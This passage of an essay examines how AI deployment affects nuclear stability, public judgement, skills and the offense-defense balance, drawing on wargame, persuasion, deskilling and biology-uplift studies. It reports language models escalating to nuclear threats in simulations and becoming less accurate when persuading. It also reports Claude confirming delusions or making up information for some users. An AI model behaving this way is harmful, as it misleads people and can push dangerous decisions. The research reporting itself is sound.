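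Geist and Lohn argue, however, that a tracking system can cause trouble without working, as long as it looks capable, and that one that nearly works might be even more dangerous than one that does. The other side can't safely ignore it, and may respond with unfamiliar weapons. Their example is Status-6, a nuclear-powered undersea drone that Russian television revealed in 2015, which they see as a response to American targeting and missile defences.

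AI can also help the submarines. Some AI researchers at the workshops argued that most machine-learning systems can be fooled by deliberately misleading inputs, which a state could use to hide its launchers. Participants also suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart, although the counterpart may not arrive first.

Shorter decision times are a separate danger. If an AI adviser could analyse an attack within seconds, leaders might feel they had to act just as quickly. Since the workshops, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But states may still be tempted to automate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites 2025 experiments by Schwartz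 and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether to carry it out.

Human control is also less likely to prevent a mistake if the humans rely on an AI system's account of what is happening. Geist and Lohn thought a proven AI adviser could reduce human error and make miscalculation less likely. But many of their experts worried that an enemy could hack it, corrupt its training data or feed it false information.

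### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how such advisers might behave by asking language models to play national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues, who summarise the study, add that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

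In a longer contest that Payne published in February 2026, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action from thirty options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

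The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and signals as well as attacks. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline, where it sometimes escalated very suddenly. A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may therefore give quite different advice under time pressure.

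In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This fits Powell's mechanism, but the models may have been following their instructions, since the rising power was told that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also produced a winner, and leaders don't usually think about a nuclear crisis in terms of winning.

In the newest of these studies, published in August 2026, Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each version of every question five times, for about 380,000 responses in all. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

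Each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers to the escalation questions. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The combined rate averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of the variation between states may reflect their actual policies, since models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

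The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again.

Payne concluded that the taboo against using nuclear weapons didn't restrain his models, but in a newer study by Jensen and colleagues, models almost never chose to use them. The format may explain much of the difference. Payne's models had to respond to an opponent turn after turn, often while losing, whereas the models in the newer study faced one decision at a time. Neither format shows what a real government would do, because leaders have staff, allies and time to ask for more information, and they know that they and their families may die.

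Jensen and colleagues list further limits. They had no human answers to the same questions, so nobody can say whether the models were more aggressive than officials would be. The answer choices left out conditional offers and private messages. When they repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. A system that a defence ministry had set up with its own documents and instructions might also behave differently. The simulations are a good reason to distrust a single answer from a model, but they don't give a probability of war.

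### Better warning and a hotline

AI could also make war less likely. More accurate intelligence would help leaders recognise a false alarm, as RAND noted when announcing its report (Space War's *By 2040 artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*). Better monitoring would help states check that others were keeping a treaty, which would address the problem of broken promises in Powell's account. One group at the RAND workshops suggested that an AI system could run an arms-control treaty by itself, watching for violations and ruling on them.

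The participants were more doubtful about controlling AI. Some thought it could be controlled through the small number of factories that make advanced chips, but most thought arms control for AI was impractical or would require unacceptable measures. They expressed these doubts before governments began holding summits on advanced AI.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

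In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

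The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He expected the next meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for Shenzhen around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, to advance their AI dialogue. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

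A channel like this would mainly help with accidents. Payne's games included random accidents, in which the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only that model of the mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. A hotline would let a government explain an accident, but the other side would have to believe it, and a state planning an attack could use the same excuse. Shared testing methods might make such explanations easier to check. The channel would help much less when a state correctly believed it was falling behind, because the agreement doesn't slow the race or divide its benefits.

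### How much war adds to the risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that roughly a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not go to war. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. He thinks war adds more risk than most of the individual dangers he examines.

On Ord's estimates, a modest effect of AI deployment on races between developers would add more existential risk than a large effect on war. If deployment doubled war's contribution, it would add another 1.7 percentage points, which is serious but much less than the 10 points Ord assigns to unaligned AI. If races made an AI catastrophe just a fifth more likely, they would add 2 points. The two effects overlap, since a war or the fear of one would push governments to deploy military AI in a hurry, and Ord's figures presumably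 include some of these effects already.

### What would settle the question

AI companies' internal records would provide better evidence about races. They would show whether companies shorten safety tests or move computing power away from safety research after a rival releases a strong model, and whether a company with a large lead takes more care, as Armstrong and colleagues predict. An outside auditor with access to several companies' records could compare them without publishing the companies' secrets.

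To study AI advice in crises, researchers could give the same scenarios to experienced officials and randomly assign some of them an AI adviser. If the advised groups escalated more often, or agreed with the model's first recommendation whatever it was, that result would be much more informative than simulations in which models play both sides. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting human answers and studying how people and models decide together.

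Preventive war is harder to study because it depends on what governments privately expect. Historians may learn whether any government seriously considered attacking over AI, and how large a shift in power it expected. Until then, the most useful public sign may be whether China and the United States let each other verify limits on their most powerful systems. A government that expected AI to shift power suddenly would want such limits on its rival. Its willingness to accept the same limits would show how much it feared the race compared with losing it.

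## Does AI deployment improve or weaken human judgement?

Two governments can agree to limit their most powerful AI systems only if enough people on each side recognise the danger and settle on a response. The same is true of pandemics and nuclear weapons. This requires reasonably accurate public knowledge, and individuals who can check a result and notice a machine's mistakes. AI deployment affects both, because people now discuss politics with chatbots and hand over tasks they used to practise themselves. If it left people worse informed, or less able to manage without help (the enfeeblement that Critch and Krueger describe), many existential risks could grow at once. It could also leave people better informed and more capable, and there is some experimental evidence for each outcome.

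### How well AI persuades

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. After the conversation, participants' agreement with that position, rated from 0 to 100, averaged 9.4 points higher than a control group's. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and a month later 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

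Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, despite the common worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. Telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, making them 27% more persuasive than when they were simply told to persuade. Training also mattered. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A small open model became about as persuasive as the weaker version when a second system picked the best of its draft replies, so persuasive AI won't necessarily be limited to a few large companies.

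The most worrying result was that the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking found that about 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. On average, a model made about 6 checkable claims per conversation and got 16% of them wrong, or about one false claim. In the most persuasive settings, it made about 22 and got 30% wrong, or six or seven false claims.

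The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce a lot of factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set AI against skilled persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best performers won up to £1,000.

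| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how many claims it can fit into a conversation.

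Participants were poor at noticing which of those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that the other side had lied, and inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Someone with a true warning about a new pathogen could use such a system, but so could a company that wanted people to ignore the warning, and this evidence suggests that being right would give the person with the warning little advantage.

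The effects were also fairly short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, talking with AI increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a control group, by over three times as much as talking with a professional canvasser did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

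Frequent conversations might have a larger effect. Suppose each one moves a person by 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the shift would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. These estimates are probably too high, since people would have heard the arguments before, and they assume that nobody argues the other side in between.

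Both studies assigned people to conversations at random, so they are good evidence that the conversations caused the shifts. It is less clear how often people would have such conversations if researchers weren't paying them. The median conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes, and few people choose to spend that long on a dense argument about housing policy.

### Conversations that correct and reconcile

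AI's ability to persuade people can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

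This effect lasted better than that of the political persuasion, which shrank by more than half in a month. One possible reason is that the model answered each believer's own evidence, leaving them less to support the belief. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that later research has shown AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. So the 2024 result shows what a model can do when asked to correct an error, and people will also use models for other purposes.

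Societies also need to agree on a response. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested whether AI could help people agree. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on divisive questions, and an AI system called the Habermas Machine drafted a statement it predicted the group would endorse. The system then revised the draft in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

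A 56% preference is modest, but a machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once. A harder problem is that a group can agree on something wrong. A system that searches for a statement everyone can accept may settle on a response to a danger that is too weak, which the group might have noticed if it had argued for longer. A useful follow-up would give groups a problem with a known answer and test whether mediation brings them closer to it.

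### When true evidence looks fake

AI can also damage public knowledge without persuading anyone of anything. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get from the existence of convincing fakes. Someone caught on a genuine recording can say that AI made it. As fakes become more common, viewers who can't identify them have less reason to trust even a genuine recording. They should be 99% confident in any one such recording if one in a hundred is fake, but only 50% confident if half are.

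In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing true stories about scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The tactic worked when people had read the story but mostly failed when they had seen a video. The experiments took place before tools for making realistic video were widely available, so the tactic may now work better against video.

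Outside experiments, people have tried to discredit real evidence by suggesting that AI made it. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but they did not persuade the judge. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Reporters could refute him quickly because other cameras had recorded the same crowd. Neither case shows how many people believed the excuse, or how often a similar one works when there is only one recording.

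Evidence of a catastrophic danger may well have only one source. For example, it might be a leaked safety test from an AI company or a video from inside a weapons laboratory, and the organisation responsible would have a strong motive to call it a fabrication.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The evidence on practised skills is smaller in scale, and the best-known example comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems can mark possible growths on the camera image. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun using it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using the system and in 22.4% afterwards.

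The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group. Changes in the patients, season or workload could have caused the fall, so the study doesn't establish that AI did.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before the period with AI, 39.5% during it and 36.3% afterwards. The increase from before to after almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly. It was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after.

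The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a moderate loss of skill would fit both. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a range of 11% to 47%. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the system while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and none worked without AI throughout, the Norwegian study can't firmly separate the effect of AI from the effect of time either.

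AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in the examinations they later performed. The comparison included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

A loss of unaided skill can be worth accepting while the tool works. Suppose that with AI a doctor detects growths in 7.6 percentage points more patients, the raw gain among the less experienced Norwegians, and that without it the doctor detects them in 6 points fewer, as in Poland. The doctor would still detect growths in more patients overall if the system was available more than about 44% of the time. The two studies counted different things, so this is only an illustration. The trade-off looks worse in a disaster, when a cyberattack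 or power failure could disable the system at every hospital at once.

### Learning with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, reports a randomised experiment on learning new skills with AI. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

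The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster and scored about four points lower out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, though four points out of 27 is nearer 15%.) The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one) and had to fix them.

The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant.

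| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
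| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Shen and Tamkin assigned people to have an assistant, but the participants chose how to use it. Better or more curious programmers may have chosen to ask about concepts, and they might have done well on the quiz anyway, so the results don't show that anybody can keep learning by asking for explanations. The experiment supports a causal claim about having the assistant, for one library and about an hour, while the table is useful only for deciding what to test next.

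The assistant was also a chatbot, so people had to at least type a question. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to reduce learning further because they can do a task from start to finish. But the participants had no need to remember the library after the study, and someone who needed it for work might have paid more attention.

### Handing over decisions

People also ask chatbots about more personal matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to look for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

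Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The problem was more common on some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds. Some users sent a partner messages that Claude had written and regretted it. Others came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, for example by ending relationships.

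The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would have missed any regret that came later. They also had no comparison group, and somebody who already thought he was under surveillance might have found confirmation on a website instead. The study is good evidence that such conversations happen, but not that AI made these people's judgement worse than it would have been. The proportion of worrying conversations appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set that users had rated, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

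Those ratings suggest that companies may have little commercial reason to fix the problem. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They also liked those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief, and were unhappy mainly when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Critch expects customers to demand AI that does what they want, and some seem to want agreement. However, Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the type developers use to score answers during training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such replies.

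### From one person's judgement to a society's

None of these studies measured whether a society makes better or worse decisions about a catastrophic danger. This is hard to infer from effects on individuals, because a group's decisions can get worse even when every member's judgement improves.

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a danger is real. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all instead follow the recommendation of the same AI adviser, which is right 90% of the time, each person becomes much more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because everyone is wrong whenever the adviser is.

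Even if just 30 of 101 people follow the adviser when it is wrong and the other 71 judge for themselves, the majority reaches the right answer only about 3% of the time.

The adviser would help a great deal if people were usually mistaken. If each person were right 45% of the time, an unaided majority would be right only about 16% of the time. People's mistakes are also not fully independent even without AI, since they read the same newspapers and trust the same experts, so the 98% figure overstates how often an unaided majority would be right. Whether AI improves collective judgement therefore depends on how often it is right about the questions that matter most, and on how many people rely on systems that make the same mistakes.

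Public opinion also has to influence the people who make decisions. A few officials may handle a nuclear crisis or the first days of an outbreak, and the average voter's view will hardly matter then. Public opinion can matter over a longer period, such as when a legislature is considering rules for AI companies. A lasting two-point shift in opinion could affect a close vote but would make little difference to a measure that most people already supported.

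Lost skill seems to lead most directly to catastrophe where people supervise AI itself. If programmers write 100 serious faults into a system and reviewers catch 90% of them, ten get through. If reviewers who learned with AI catch only 80%, twenty get through. But if the AI also writes code with half as many faults, only ten get through again. Shen and Tamkin's experiment provides evidence only about the reviewers' skill, and that evidence is indirect because the quiz didn't ask anyone to find a dangerous fault in a real system.

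Most lost skills won't matter this much. As Sharma and colleagues point out, people with satellite navigation don't need to know how to steer by the stars. The skills to watch are the ones people need for checking an AI system's work or coping when the system fails.

Critch and Krueger's ARCHES proposes metrics of human ability, which could show whether these skills are declining. A useful test would measure the same person's performance with AI, without it, and with an AI system that gives a wrong answer. The third condition matters most for supervision, but ordinary productivity figures leave it out. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why measurements of skill are scarce. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't show what they learned. Regularly testing random samples of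 doctors, engineers and officials would help fill that gap.

Researchers could study collective judgement directly by giving groups old warnings whose outcomes are known, including some false alarms, with the identifying details changed. Some groups would share one AI adviser, some would have several different ones and some would have none. The researchers could count how many real dangers each group recognised and check whether it agreed on a response that would have worked. They could also ask people every year to tell genuine recordings from fakes, to see whether people are rejecting more of the genuine ones.

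It would be best to start studying this soon, because comparison groups are getting harder to find. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

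## Does AI deployment help attackers more than defenders?

An assistant that teaches a beginner an unfamiliar programming library could also teach someone to break into a hospital's computers, or help the hospital find its weaknesses first. AI can also speed up research, which in biology may bring better vaccines but also new ways to make a disease worse. Critch and Krueger use the term "hazardous deliverables" for dangerous technologies that people might develop with AI's help, though people developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without it. ARCHES does not cover hazardous deliverables, but it says that similar principles of oversight could address them.

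Hazardous deliverables count as flow-through effects because AI contributes to the harm indirectly, by changing what scientists discover and therefore what everybody else can destroy or protect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) instead treats AI-aided weapons as a direct risk, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts biological and cyber attacks under misuse. Those classifications are fair when an attacker gets instructions from a chatbot, but an attacker might instead use a published method or a cheap machine that exists only because AI sped up the research. Training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests does not stop an attacker who never asks them anything.

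### If bombs had been easy to make

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to build. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his thought experiment, glass, metal and a battery are enough. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s and tries to keep it secret. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop their research without telling them why, and somebody else would work it out anyway. Governments can't confiscate every piece of glass. Only a few people would want to use such a bomb, but they would destroy many cities.

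Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention threatens human extinction.

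Bostrom thinks the world is exposed because states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably solve their shared problems. He also thinks people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He regards his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

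He estimates that halving the number of these people would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a future invention. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in any of five tenfold ranges, from 1–10 up to 10,000–100,000. Halving the number of attackers moves it about 0.3 of the way across one range, which lowers the chance of devastation by about 6 percentage points. By the same reasoning, an AI system that doubled the number of capable attackers would raise that chance by about 6 points.

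Bostrom's most general remedy for the worst inventions is surveillance. He describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers intervene if it looks suspicious. AI might soon make this affordable, which would help defenders. The same surveillance would also help a government that wanted to stay in power forever, so protection against one existential risk could increase another.

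### Getting the protective technology first

Surveillance on that scale would be less necessary if protective technologies arrived before the dangerous ones, an approach called "differential technological development." Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, but the idea may be much older. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of the Mohists of ancient China, who taught cities to defend themselves in order to make aggressive war impractical.

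*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests that governments and funders delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and advance defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes. It cites low-emission energy as a technology whose timing people can influence to prevent harm. In biology, a system for spotting outbreaks would be a defensive technology, while better containment would be a safety technology because it makes existing research safer. A substitute might let scientists answer the same question without handling a dangerous virus.

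Favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones works only if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. General-purpose AI makes this harder because a model that is good at biology may help people make both vaccines and pathogens. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore propose speeding up particular applications rather than AI in general. Nielsen adds that markets would have to favour protective technology, but companies can make money from dangerous technology too.

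Bostrom also points out that a head start gains time but doesn't solve the problem if attack still has the advantage over defence once both technologies are mature.

### Cost, spread and a single success

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures the balance by comparing what the defender spends with the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. If it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, attacking is expensive relative to defending. But this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, an attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall that covers all of it is worth much more than twice as much.

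Garfinkel and Dafoe expect extra spending to help attackers at first, because they can exploit gaps, and to help defenders once few gaps remain. They find this pattern in simple models of both invasions and cyberattacks. An example with invented numbers shows how it could happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, AI gives attackers and defenders the same chance of finding each one, they search independently, and defenders repair whatever they find. If that chance is 10%, attackers would find on average 9 flaws that defenders had missed. The average rises to 25 when the chance is 50% and falls back to 9 when it is 90%.

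| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attackers find, on average | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better AI makes the program less safe until each side can find half the flaws, and safer after that. Defenders still have to find nearly all the flaws before attackers are usually left with none to exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that a program nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, so this is possible in principle. In practice, companies keep adding code, which can introduce new flaws.

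The example also assumes that everybody benefits from a repair immediately. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* discusses organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. Some badly protected organisations have presumably escaped attack only because attackers don't have enough labour to exploit every weakness, and AI could provide that labour.

Sometimes an attacker needs only one success. If there are 1,000 attempts a year and a defence stops 99.9% of them, one gets through on average, and at least one gets through in about 63% of years. If AI doubled the number of attempts, the defence would have to stop 99.95% to keep the risk the same.

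How much an advantage for attackers matters depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorists would then be more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If five such people could instead make a biological agent that killed billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

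### What novices managed in a laboratory

Biology may favour attackers over defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that developing a cure for an engineered pathogen would take longer than making and releasing it, and notes that many existing viruses still have no cure. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable protein-prediction system might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and adds that AI may tilt the balance further. These arguments are mostly about biology, and they leave open how much AI helps attackers in practice.

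The best public evidence on beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

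Over eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

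Other results hint at a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An analysis they added afterwards, pooling all five tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required precise genetic sequences. On the one task where the researchers checked, people who used the models more did no better. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Beginners may learn some manual skills better by watching someone do them than by reading a model's reply.

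Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sound more alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. A good plan can still fail in the laboratory. Suppose 10% of beginners can write a feasible plan without AI, 50% can with it, and 5% of those plans succeed. AI then raises the overall success rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. But the increase will be much smaller if the people who can write a plan only with AI are also the least able to carry it out. The trial by Hong and colleagues is more informative about overall success because participants had to both plan the work and do it.

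The trial is less informative about future attackers. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. However, real attackers would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which the trial provided.

The trial also excluded experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and they cite demonstrations in which AI helped trained researchers work faster. Far fewer people have that training, but each starts with a much better chance of success. If experts already account for most of the danger, a small improvement in their abilities could add more danger than a large improvement in beginners' abilities. Bostrom suggests closer screening of applicants to certain laboratories, which might reduce the danger from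 experts for the first few years, while the technology still requires specialists.

### Vaccines, detection and screening

AI may help design vaccines, but testing and manufacturing them often take much longer than design. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. In December, Britain authorised the first vaccine to have completed large trials. By then, the disease had killed more than a million people. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened that delay very little. Speeding up the trials and manufacturing would have helped much more, but AI can do only part of that work.

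Earlier detection could make a larger difference. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is 1/64 the size, and health authorities might then contain it without a vaccine. Bostrom considers outbreak monitoring a mainly protective technology because it is of little use to an attacker.

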